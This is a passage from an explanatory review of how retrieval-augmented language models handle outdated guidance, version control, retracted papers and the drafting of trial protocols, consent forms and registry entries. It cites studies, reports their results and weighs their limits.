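Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only applicable passages and, if there were none, to answer that they had insufficient information. When the models received only the inapplicable passage, wrong answers of this kind fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. However, accuracy with only the correct passage also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a more extreme result for a model instructed to answer only from the supplied text. Given three off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could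 answer 83.7% of the questions from memory. That would be frustrating in a general chatbot, but it is close to ideal in protocol writing, because the writer learns that a source is missing.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, offers an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that weights each part of the input as the model writes. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

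a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Here s* is the score the model assigns to the evidence, and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of everything else in the input. If a thousand other tokens each score 10 points lower than the evidence, the evidence still gets about 96% of the attention, but a single other token with the same score as the evidence takes half.

Liu tested whether language models could find made-up facts, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," in longer text. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, found the code 96–100% of the time among up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When similar statements replaced the neutral text, including some that gave other codes for the river, accuracy fell to 11–21%. In shorter inputs, five small models were at least 97% accurate when none of the similar statements was about the same item.

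Part of this failure is unavoidable, because nothing in the text shows which code is correct. A retrieval system creates the same problem when it supplies the draft and final versions of a guidance document without labeling them. Removing or labeling conflicting passages is therefore likely to help more than shortening the input.

### When the source contradicts the model's memory

A source can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between two supplied sources and from inconsistencies within the model's memory. It cites earlier research in which a model's answer depended strongly on whether the supplied evidence was coherent. That finding is encouraging for regulated writing, where the source should take priority over the model's memory.

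*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that models were least likely to accept supplied text about facts that change over time. Whether a fact changes predicted this resistance better than how well known it is. Reporting deadlines and safety requirements can change, so a model may repeat an outdated one even when the retrieved document gives the current one. A team can check for this by altering a deadline in a test passage and seeing which deadline appears in the answer.

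A model can also stop relying on its memory without making good use of the source. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), models averaged 75% when given only the concepts needed to solve a problem, but 51% when they had to find those concepts in related documents. They often abandoned a workable line of reasoning from memory and then failed to build a new one from the documents. The omissions in the medical study may have a similar cause.

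### Do whole documents work better?

Pasting in the whole document avoids the search but gives the model much more irrelevant text. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) compared this with retrieval in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, extracting details such as endpoints, treatments and visit schedules from 23 trial protocols. GPT-4o scored 62.6% with the whole protocol. A retrieval system that used GPT-4o mini for most items and GPT-4o for visit schedules scored 69.6%. A later version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 reached 87.8%, but the team didn't test those models on whole protocols, so the gain can't be credited to retrieval.

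The better method depended on the type of information:

| Information | Whole protocol | Retrieval, GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | 90.6% | 77.6% |
| General information | 78.6% | 76.1% |
| Adverse events | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Treatments | 53.1% | 68.6% |

Babaeipour and colleagues attribute the poor result on entry criteria to long lists that exceeded the embedding model's 512-token limit. Retrieval did better on information scattered through the protocol, such as adverse events, but it also had the advantage of a separate prompt for each item or small group of items, while the whole-protocol method used one prompt per category. All three researchers work for the company that built the retrieval system.

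Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. In *RAG-X* (2026), three small models answering questions about clinical guidelines and other medical sources nearly always did better with retrieval than with whole documents. In *LongR* (2026), a model trained to reason over long inputs beat several retrieval systems, because passages that match a question can leave out the context that connects them. Which approach works better seems to depend partly on how well the model handles long inputs.

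Open-weight models have invented answers more often when given longer inputs. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 of them about people, things or details that didn't appear in the supplied documents. With 32,000 tokens of input, the best model invented an answer 1.2% of the time. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and all 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers more than 10% of the time. Roig works for an AI company and generated the documents from templates, so the rates for real guidance may differ.

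Newer models seem less affected by input length alone. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy on abstract puzzles fell by only 2.2 points, a statistically insignificant drop, when extra puzzles lengthened the input from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. The test didn't check whether the model would invent a missing fact, which matters more in a protocol. Long inputs may also be unnecessary. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that leading models lost little or no accuracy when software regularly condensed their input to keep it short.

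Combining facts from a long record is still difficult even for the best models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests this on long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurers review. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%.

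## Does retrieval keep the text up to date?

A retrieval system is only as current as its index, as the 2020 experiment with world leaders showed, so whether the text is up to date depends on how carefully the team manages its sources.

### Five cases and a five-day-old guideline

The clearest test of whether retrieval keeps answers up to date involves hepatitis B. The World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 treatment guideline on March 29, 2024. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on April 3 and 4, before it could have learned the new version. A physician wrote five patient cases for which the two guidelines gave different answers. One patient had raised liver enzymes and a viral load of 3,000 units per milliliter. The 2024 guideline recommends treating such patients above 2,000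 units, while the 2015 threshold was 20,000. GPT-4 answered each case from memory, then again with the new guideline attached.

Seven physicians judged whether the answers for five cases agreed with the 2024 guideline. Agreement rose from 18 of 35 judgments (51%) for answers generated without the guideline to 32 of 35 (91%) for answers generated with it.

The 51% is surprisingly high, given that the 2015 advice was wrong or incomplete in every case and Siepmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 mostly followed it when it had no document. Some raters may have accepted vague answers, and agreement between raters was only fair (Gwet's coefficient, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.52). GPT-4 also gave its second answer in the same chat as its first, so the two weren't independent.

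The model is now several generations old, and newer ones have probably seen the 2024 guideline in training, but they will still lack any revisions made after their training. A more important limit is that the team attached the whole guideline, so the system didn't have to search for it. The study is good evidence that a model will use a new guideline when given one, but it doesn't test whether a retrieval system would find that guideline among older versions.

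### What models remember without a source

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* reports a much larger test of memory, with 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between versions of medical guidelines. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the current one 55% of the time and the outdated one 25%.

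Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, but it declined gradually instead of dropping at the knowledge cutoff. One likely reason is that older guidelines appear more often in training data, because other texts have had more time to cite and discuss them. A team therefore can't assume that a model will answer accurately about a guideline just because the guideline came out before the cutoff.

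The models were even worse at recalling what earlier versions of guidelines had recommended, with only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current recommendations. This matters when someone has to judge an older protocol by the rules of its time. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on past recommendations from 38% to 52%, a larger gain than any search tool produced on current ones. In one failure, the agent found the right guideline but answered incorrectly after a web search added other documents that may have conflicted with it.

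A model's knowledge goes out of date faster in some fields than in others. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had experts review questions from MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centers. The experts found that 92.2% of the questions on the main type of liver cancer still matched the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of those on non-small cell lung cancer did. The NCCN updates its lung guideline four to six times a year and its liver guideline one to three times.

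An outdated answer key can also lower the score of a model trained on newer guidance. When Huang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 4B on current guidelines, its score fell from 33% to 23% on MedGUIDE's lung questions but rose from 45% to 58% on lung cancer cases with up-to-date answers. Anyone testing whether a system is up to date should first check the date of the answer key.

### How a withdrawn draft can win the search

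Different versions of a document are so alike that an embedding search can barely separate them. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software manuals. A user asks for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.0 doesn't have the setting but later versions do, so their pages match the question better and the search ranks the version 2.0 page last of seven.

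The same thing can happen with guidance. In an invented example, a medical writer asks in December 2026, "How long should participants use contraception after the last dose?" The index contains these four chunks:

| Source | Text | Cosine similarity (rank) | Main words shared with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance, 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | Participants should use contraception for 3 months after the last dose | 0.90 (1) | 5 |
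| Journal commentary on the draft, 2023 | The agency would have participants use contraception for 3 months | 0.84 (2) | 3 |
| Final guidance, June 2025 | Pregnancy prevention should continue for 6 months once treatment ends | 0.79 (3) | 0 |
| Amendment, in force from March 1, 2026 | In section 4.2, replace "6 months" with "7 months" | 0.31 (4) | 0 |

The correct answer is seven months. If the system passes the top two chunks to the model, the answer will probably be three months, and two sources will appear to confirm it. Hybrid retrieval doesn't help, because the draft and the commentary also rank highest in the keyword search. The final guidance ranks lower only because the regulator reworded the sentence. The amendment ranks last because it mentions neither contraception nor a dose.

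A rule can also be amended more than once. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a question about which grade of concrete to use in a station, where the answer depends on successive changes in documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. An ordinary search returns text from all three without showing which rule still applies.

A model often gives a wrong answer when it is given an outdated passage, even if it can answer correctly from memory. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where new official information had replaced an earlier answer. They gave each model an outdated document only for questions it had already answered correctly from memory. Llama switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models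 are also affected. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. This makes retrieval useful, but it also makes an outdated source harmful. Instructing a model to rely only on the supplied text, which otherwise suits regulated writing, further increases the risk of harm from an outdated source.

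Those tests supplied the outdated document without the current one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models given both. Adding outdated passages to current ones cut performance by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave the current date and each document's last-modified date, and told the model to prefer the newest information. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, so newer models may perform better.

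### Keeping the versions apart

Most of the remedies belong in the index's metadata. Besides each document's type and status, the team should record the dates on which it took effect and stopped applying. This information should come from the regulator's website, because a PDF of a draft can't show that the regulator later withdrew it. A version applies on a given date *t* if

start date ≤ *t* < end date

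with no end date for a version still in force. This rule also lets the team keep old versions for questions about the past instead of deleting them.

The next step is to filter by these labels before the search. In the contraception example, limiting the search to guidance in force removes the draft and the commentary, so the final guidance and its amendment become the top two. If the system filtered after the search instead, it would discard both of its top two chunks and have nothing left to give the model.

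Stuhlmann and colleagues measured how much a filter can help. On questions about software manuals, GPT-5.4 mini was 40.5% accurate with ordinary retrieval and 85.5% accurate with a system that first identified the right document and version. About one question in six was only about which versions exist, which is easy to answer from the labels, so the gain on questions about content is probably smaller. On questions about five amended UK laws, the team's full system answered 68–75% correctly across four models, compared with 21–26% for ordinary retrieval. At least a quarter of its answers were still wrong, and no legal practitioner reviewed the questions.

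Sorting by date is a poor substitute for a filter, because the newest document may not be the one in force. A regulator can publish a draft revision while the older final guidance still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tried a ranking method that favored recent documents and looked for signs that one had replaced another. The share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and the method depended on accurate dates.

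A filter doesn't guarantee that the search finds the amendment. If the index held fifty other current passages about contraception, the amendment would rank below them all. The solution is to store a link from section 4.2 to the amendment, so that the system always retrieves the two together. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a register of such links for 111 Indian regulatory documents on rooftop solar power. Each of the 186 links connects an old clause to the one that changes it. The register also gives the effective date, a quotation and a label for whether the new clause replaces all of the old one, replaces part of it or amends it. An AI assistant extracted the links, and the team checked and corrected the register.

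Links between versions can also help answer the question "What has changed since our last protocol?" The answer may not appear in any document, because a new version often gives the new rule without the old one. Stuhlmann and colleagues used software to compare consecutive versions in advance and store each difference as a searchable record. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 59% to 86% for software changes that no document stated.

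Models also need to be told what the dates mean. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date their answers had to apply to. With dates alone, the answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A label such as "Withdrawn in 2025; do not use for current trials" is therefore safer than "Draft, 2022".

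References should include the same details. A reviewer can identify the text the writer used from "Final guidance, June 2025, section 4.2, as amended March 1, 2026; checked December 5, 2026." A web address alone isn't enough, because the page behind it can change or disappear.

Finally, the team has to keep the index current. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that updates its store of financial and other regulatory provisions every night, with new provisions appearing after a median of 18 hours.

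That is fast enough for a protocol that takes months to write, but a yearly index refresh is not. Rules can also change while a draft is in review, so the team should check every reference again just before submission.

*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these steps for the guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which the society updates on a rolling schedule. The system flags guidelines whose text identifies them as updates. After it drafts an answer, a separate check looks for outdated claims. Each warning must quote the newer passage, which prevents the checker from relying on its own memory of what changed.

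Results were mixed on test questions that named both an outdated standard and the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SentryLine answered 59% of these fully correctly, compared with 44–51% for three ordinary retrieval systems and 57% for the model alone. With DeepSeek-R1, SentryLine scored 51%, while the best ordinary system, a plain keyword search, scored 62%. ASCO's own assistant scored 13%. SentryLine's largest gains over ordinary retrieval came on questions that required reasoning or plain language for patients, so version control may explain little of them.

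### Retracted papers

A journal can retract a paper years after publication, and copies without the notice stay in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. The models had no web access, but every retraction predated their training cutoffs by at least nine months. The models still classified 82–88% of the articles as not retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, the reason they gave was often wrong.

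Web access doesn't reliably solve this. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine AI tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, ranging from a general overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, did so for none. Depending on the tool, topic overviews included retracted work without a warning for 13% to 53% of the articles. The sample is small, and paid or newer versions may do better.

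A model may rarely cite retracted work because it fails to find it, rather than because it screens it out. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted articles in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

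The safest approach is to have software look up each paper's status instead of asking the model. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking references against Crossref, a registry of publications, and PubMed's retraction notices. A team should run these checks when it adds a paper to the index and again before submission, because the journal may retract the paper in between.

### Can agents find out what has changed?

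All these methods rely on someone having already issued the new rule. It is harder to work out from new research which parts of a guideline need to change. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested this on a German guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare group of blood cancers. In August 2025 they gave the 2021 version to two deep research agents, one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other on OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The agents searched the web and proposed updates. An expert committee was already revising the guideline, but its drafts were confidential until publication in October, so the agents couldn't copy them.

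Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the committee's revision. They gave an agent one point for each change it fully predicted and half a point for a partial match.

| Part of the guideline | Changes | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and biology | 3 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Treatment after relapse, new drugs | 6 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| First treatment | 8 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
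| Special cases | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 30 | 40.0% | 36.7% |

A third physician, who didn't know which agent had written which proposal, gave similar totals of 38.3% and 35.0%.

The agents did best on prominent news, such as new disease classifications and the five-year survival results of a major drug trial. They missed less prominent developments, including the changed role of PET/CT scans in staging and new evidence on radiation doses.

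The agents also proposed changes that the committee didn't make. They often treated modest or early results as reasons to change practice. They predicted that a new drug combination would replace the standard one, while the committee kept both as options. They also presented drugs approved in the US or Japan as the current standard for a German guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points to a related risk that models trained mostly on US medical text may default to US conventions. For a trial sponsor, following another country's rule can be as harmful as following an outdated one.

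The proposals contained many factual errors. The o4-mini-high agent invented 12 studies and gave the wrong data for real ones 15 times. It reported 11 of 13 trial results, such as survival times, correctly in the first half of its text, but only 5 of 13 in the second. Gemini reported 20 of 23 correctly overall. Around a fifth of each agent's sources were news reports.

Knauer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was combining the evidence, not finding it, because the trial data were public. When they gave o4-mini-high the name of one study at a time, it extracted 99.2% of the details correctly. But the references suggest that the search was also a problem. The committee added 26 publications, of which o4-mini-high cited three and Gemini cited one, although different papers can support the same change.

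These scores come from one rare disease and two models that are now more than a year old. The committee had also rewritten much of the guideline, which made its changes harder to predict than those in a routine update. A committee's choices depend partly on judgment, so some of the agents' proposals that were scored as wrong may have been reasonable.

Agents have done better when people work alongside them. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for and assess evidence, and experts make the final decisions. On 12 datasets from British eye-care guidelines, the system found 89% of the relevant literature and matched 92% of the recommendations. Each dataset took under three hours, and people were involved for about 29% of that time. These results are only loosely comparable with the German test, because the British guidelines were already public and the models may have been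 trained on them.

Knauer and colleagues also found a more modest use for models in checking finished text. In December 2025 they used Gemini to look for errors in 28 recently updated German cancer guidelines and o4-mini-high to review the results. The errors they found included a guideline that still described a maintenance treatment as "off-label" (outside its approved uses) after regulators had extended its approval. Each guideline cost less than $0.50 to check, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the results. Nobody searched the guidelines independently for errors the models had missed, so a check that finds no errors doesn't prove that a text is current.

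## Does retrieval improve drafts of protocols, consent forms and registry entries?

A draft can follow the latest guidance and still omit a required element or put the main safety finding after pages of method. Researchers check for such problems with checklists, expert ratings and comparisons with human-written documents. Retrieval raises some of these scores a lot and others hardly at all, so which measure a study used matters as much as its result.

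### Protocols that follow the guidance

In *From RAGs to riches*, Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write two sections of trial protocols, the endpoints and the eligibility criteria (the rules on who may take part). They compared GPT-4 using only its training with a GPT-4 agent that could search regulatory guidance, a copy of the ClinicalTrials.gov database and the scientific literature before writing. Both received the same short prompt, which named the section, disease and trial phase and told the model to focus on FDA guidance.

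Each version wrote 140 drafts covering 14 diseases. These came from only 28 different assignments, because GPT-4's output varies from run to run and the team requested each section five times. GPT-4 also did much of the grading, by marking yes or no for each requirement on a list that the team had drawn up with experts.

| Measure | GPT-4 from memory | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Follows guidance, eligibility criteria | about 33% | about 86% |
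| Follows guidance, endpoints | about 50% | about 73% |
| Correct medical terminology | over 99% | similar |
| Relevant to the disease and phase | over 80% | similar |
| References correct and appropriate | no score | nearly 80% |

Only the gains in following guidance remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Terminology had almost no room to improve. Drafts written without retrieval sounded right even when they departed from the guidance, so correct terminology is not enough to show that a draft complies.

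For a phase 3 tuberculosis trial, GPT-4 without retrieval proposed excluding people with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. FDA guidance recommends including people with HIV, because so many tuberculosis patients also have HIV, and including the other groups if feasible. Exclusions like these are common in protocols, which is probably why the model proposed them and why a hurried reviewer might let them through. Doctors would have learned little from the resulting trial about many of the patients they treat.

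The size of the gain needs careful interpretation because the team gave the agent guidance and then graded its drafts on whether they followed guidance. This fairly tests a narrow skill, since a protocol should follow guidance and the model did badly without it, but it doesn't show that retrieval leads to a better trial. The request named no drug, so the grading couldn't show whether an endpoint suited the treatment. The graders also looked at each section separately, and nobody checked whether the endpoints suited the people eligible for the trial.

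GPT-4 graded its own output, and the article doesn't report how often its grades matched a person's. Any bias toward its own writing should have raised both versions' scores about equally, but GPT-4 may have missed errors that came from misreading a requirement.

The score for references doesn't show whether retrieval improved them. The abstract reports about 40% or less for GPT-4 without retrieval, but according to the article, this version didn't supply references, so there was nothing to score. Even with retrieval, about one reference in five failed the check.

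Markey and colleagues also didn't compare the drafts with ones by human writers, arguing that writers differ too much to provide a single standard. That's reasonable, but it means the study doesn't show whether a medical writer would rather start from one of these drafts or from an old protocol. All the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which paid for the study. The time savings they report are their own observations from other projects, and the experiment didn't measure them.

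GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Sino-US-DrugQA* showed that current models have learned much more about drug regulation, so retrieval might help them less.

Telling the model what to cover can help too. *POET* (2026) describes a system that guides a model along set dimensions of meaning as it writes eligibility criteria. Guided drafts consistently scored higher than unguided ones on the team's rubric. The advantage of explicit instructions is even clearer for consent forms, where a study compared such instructions directly with ordinary retrieval.

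### Consent forms need complete lists

A search works best when one passage contains the answer. A consent form has to describe every procedure a participant will undergo and the important risks of each, and a protocol may spread this information over a hundred pages. If the search returns ten passages that mention blood tests and scans, nothing in them shows that an eleventh passage describes a biopsy.

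In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They collected protocols and consent forms from 900 trials, mostly in cancer, and had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini draft four sections of each form: purpose, procedures, duration and risks. The ordinary system searched the protocol and received general writing instructions. InformGen, the team's own system, used the same models with two additions.

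One was a table of explicit requirements that the team drew from FDA guidance on informed consent. Eighteen of them apply to the four sections, including nine on risks and five on procedures. One of the requirements on procedures is that the form must identify tests that participants wouldn't have outside the research.

The other addition was a pair of tables extracted from the protocol. For the first table, software finds the pages containing the schedule of visits, and GPT-4o reads them as both images and text. It lists the procedures and time points, matches each procedure to its visits, and rebuilds the schedule as a spreadsheet. The second table links each procedure to its risks and their likelihood. InformGen converts the tables into short paragraphs, organized by visit or by procedure, and the model expands these into text for participants. InformGen also uses the protocol's table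 of contents to narrow the search for all other information.

| Measure | Ordinary retrieval | InformGen |
|---|---|---|
| Rules met, procedures (GPT-4o as judge) | 82–90% | near 100% |
| Rules met, risks (GPT-4o as judge) | 73–75% | near 100% |
| Key facts correct, procedures (human graders) | 30% | 75% |

Drafts written with ordinary retrieval followed the easy rules well, such as stating the purpose of the trial, but often failed to separate experimental procedures from normal care. Their failures in describing risks were more varied and included omitting the possible loss of privacy and foreseeable discomforts. Better search of the protocol might not fix such omissions, because the FDA sets the disclosure requirements and the protocol may not include them. Putting the rule in the prompt is a much more direct solution.

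Even GPT-4o mini came close to 100% when given the rules, so a larger model was hardly necessary for this part of the job. But InformGen's drafts were graded on the same rules its prompts contained, much as Markey and colleagues graded drafts on the guidance they had supplied. The rules also only require a topic to appear, not the details to be right, so a draft could meet almost every rule on procedures and still get a quarter of the key facts wrong.

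The team took those facts, such as the number of visits, from the consent form that people had written for the same trial, using up to five from each section. InformGen's advantage was largest on procedures, where a complete schedule should help most. It also lost less accuracy than ordinary retrieval as protocols grew longer, which fits the idea that search misses more when the facts are spread over more pages. The two systems were close in the section on duration. Many of the errors there came from uncertainty over what counts as active participation, which a table doesn't settle.

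Wang and colleagues changed the rules, the tables and the search together, so it isn't possible to tell from their results how much each one contributed. Every version they tested used retrieval, so InformGen's lead over the ordinary system is the benefit of adding structure to retrieval. The abstract calls the ordinary system a "vanilla" GPT-4o model, which could give the impression that the lead comes from retrieval itself.

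GPT-4o was a fairly reliable judge. Depending on the section, it accepted 84–96% of the facts that people accepted and rejected 79–95% of those that people rejected. In the worst section, it accepted about one in five of the facts that people rejected. That error rate is tolerable for comparing two systems over 900 trials but too high for approving a form.

The team also tested human correction on 20 trials. People checked the two tables against the protocol and fixed them before the system wrote anything. With GPT-4o, factual accuracy reached about 90%, some 15 to 30 percentage points above ordinary retrieval. That lead reflects both InformGen's design and the correction, because the ordinary system got no human help. The effect of correction is clearest in the section on duration, which improved substantially with it after showing little gain without it.

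Correcting the tables is an efficient use of a reviewer's time. One fix carries through to every consent form for the trial, and large trials may need a different form at each site. A reviewer can also compare a schedule with its source page fairly quickly, whereas finding a missing procedure in finished prose can mean rereading the whole protocol. The test didn't include trial participants, so it can't show whether they would understand the forms better.

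### Registry entries and their required fields

A registry entry contains less prose than a consent form, but its format is much stricter. Baluguri and Anderson (2026) built ChatCT at the University of California, Davis, to draft these entries, and describe it in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*. For each part of the entry, ChatCT runs a hybrid search of the trial's protocol and gives the top ten chunks to a GPT-4 model, along with the registry's formatting rules. The search query is the name of the part, such as "outcome measures".

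The test covered 29 completed trials, for which the system produced 219 drafts of four parts of their registry entries. Software then checked each draft for the fields that ClinicalTrials.gov requires.

| Part of the entry | Required-field compliance | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 91% | Gives "double-blind" in a sentence instead of filling in the masking field |
| Outcome measures | 79% | Vague time frame, such as "up to one year" |
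| Arms and interventions | 75% | Puts several treatment groups in one bullet point |
| Study description | 57% | Runs the brief summary and detailed description together |

The paper describes these percentages in one place as a share of the required fields and in another as a share of complete drafts. Either way, most of the faults look easy to fix. Software can offer a fixed list of options for masking or reject an entry with only one summary. A vague time frame is harder to fix, because someone has to check the protocol for the week in which staff will measure the outcome.

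Baluguri and Anderson point out that formatting scores don't measure whether the content is right, so they also used software to extract medical concepts from the drafts and look for them in the retrieved protocol text. The software matched 96.4% of 1,368 concepts, and they judged that the text supported the other 49 as well. This is good evidence that ChatCT rarely introduced a condition or drug that had no basis in the protocol text. But they accepted "kidney disease" where the text mentioned kidney infection, damage and inflammation. A registry entry that names a broader condition than the trial studies can mislead patients about whether they might be eligible.

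On the same test, the entries written by people matched the retrieved text only 30.9% of the time. The software compared them with the chunks that ChatCT had retrieved, so content from other parts of the protocol lowered the score even if it was correct.

Staff also submitted ChatCT's drafts of the four parts for three trials, and the registry accepted all of them at the first review. This is encouraging, but three trials is a very small sample, and registry staff mainly check form. The study didn't test eligibility criteria, which are among the longest and most error-prone parts of an entry.

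It also didn't include a version without retrieval. A model can't know an unpublished protocol from memory, so the useful comparison would have been between retrieval and giving the model the whole protocol. Babaeipour and colleagues made that comparison when extracting similar information, and retrieval was more accurate on average. Like InformGen, their system has a model read the visit schedule from images of the pages, because extracting only the text regularly lost the link between a visit and its procedures. Reading tables correctly may matter as much as finding the right passages, for both registry entries and consent forms.

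### Why similar text can have the wrong dose

Baluguri and Anderson also compared ChatCT's drafts with the entries that people had written, using BERTScore. This measure turns every token in both texts into an embedding that reflects its context. It then finds the closest match in the other text by cosine similarity. Precision (P) is the average best match for the draft's tokens, recall (R) is the average for the human entry's tokens, and the final score combines them:

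F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The average F1 was 0.82, which the paper calls highly similar. But suppose the registry entry gives a treatment as "50 mg once daily for 12 weeks" and the draft has "5 mg" instead of "50 mg". If each word counts as one token, six of the seven match exactly. The two doses are both numbers in the same position, so their embeddings may also be close, with a similarity of, say, 0.9. Precision and recall are then both 6.9 / 7, and a draft with a tenth of the correct dose scores 0.99. A correct draft with the wording "one 50 mg tablet each morning until week 12" would score lower because more of its words differ.

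The same happens with dates. "March 2026" and "March 2027" are nearly identical as text, but one of them may be past a trial's reporting deadline.

It is hard to tell whether 0.82 is a good score, because raw BERTScores tend to be high for almost any two pieces of English, and the paper doesn't report what ChatCT's drafts would score against the wrong trials' entries. The median was also 0.81 or 0.82 for all four parts of the entry, although their formatting compliance ranged from 57% to 91%, so the score evidently didn't reflect differences that a registry reviewer would notice at once.

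People who write the reference registry entries sometimes leave out endpoints or forget to update records, so a draft that follows the protocol exactly can lose points for including something the reference entry lacks.

Numbers need an exact check. Software can extract each dose with its unit, convert units if necessary and test whether the values are equal. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes PROVE, a system for checking the statistical tables in trial reports. Models extract values and look things up in documents, while ordinary code checks the arithmetic and logic. Such checks would also be useful for documents written by people. The paper cites corrections to material for FDA advisory committees on cancer drugs, where errors in arithmetic and patient counts had remained in the final documents.

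### Summaries and study reports

The gains from retrieval shrink when the model already has the main source. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize the results of 200 trials for clinicians, patients and health insurers, which produced 1,800 summaries. The models then wrote them all again with ten related PubMed abstracts added to the prompt.

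A small language model scored how well the trial record supported each sentence. The share of sentences that passed rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about one more sentence in every 77. The increase was highly statistically significant, but a sample of 1,800 pairs of summaries can make even a tiny difference significant.

The gain was so small because both versions of the prompt contained the trial record and told the model to use nothing else, so the abstracts could only serve as background. They might have helped a model interpret an unfamiliar outcome measure, but it wasn't supposed to take new facts from them. The study shows that extra literature adds very little to a draft that is already grounded.

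The prompts didn't keep the summaries faithful to the record either. One person rated 51 of the summaries written without retrieval on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on avoiding unsupported claims. Williams suggests that plain language requires more paraphrase and inference, which would also be a problem for consent forms.

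The automatic score did not help find these claims, since its correlation with the human ratings for them was effectively zero (−0.058). Nobody rated the summaries written with retrieval, so the study can't show whether retrieval reduced the most common failure. Settling that would require a larger set of ratings from several people.

Retrieval also gave mixed results for clinical study reports. Yan (2026), in *Schema-Preserving Generation of Clinical TLF Templates and Executable R Code*, tested models on designing the empty tables that statisticians later fill with trial results. Hybrid retrieval with a reranker averaged 85.7 out of 100, against 81.7 for a direct request. It scored 10.3 points higher than the direct request with GPT-4 and 3.5 higher with a DeepSeek model, but 6.0 lower with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek accounted for 1,644 of the 1,999 tests, so the overall average mostly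 reflects that model. The differences for GPT-4 and Claude could be due to chance.

A model did this grading too, playing five roles such as biostatistician and medical writer. On 250 templates, its scores had a correlation of 0.895 with those of human experts. Scores were lowest for tables of adverse events, which reviewers rely on to judge a drug's safety.

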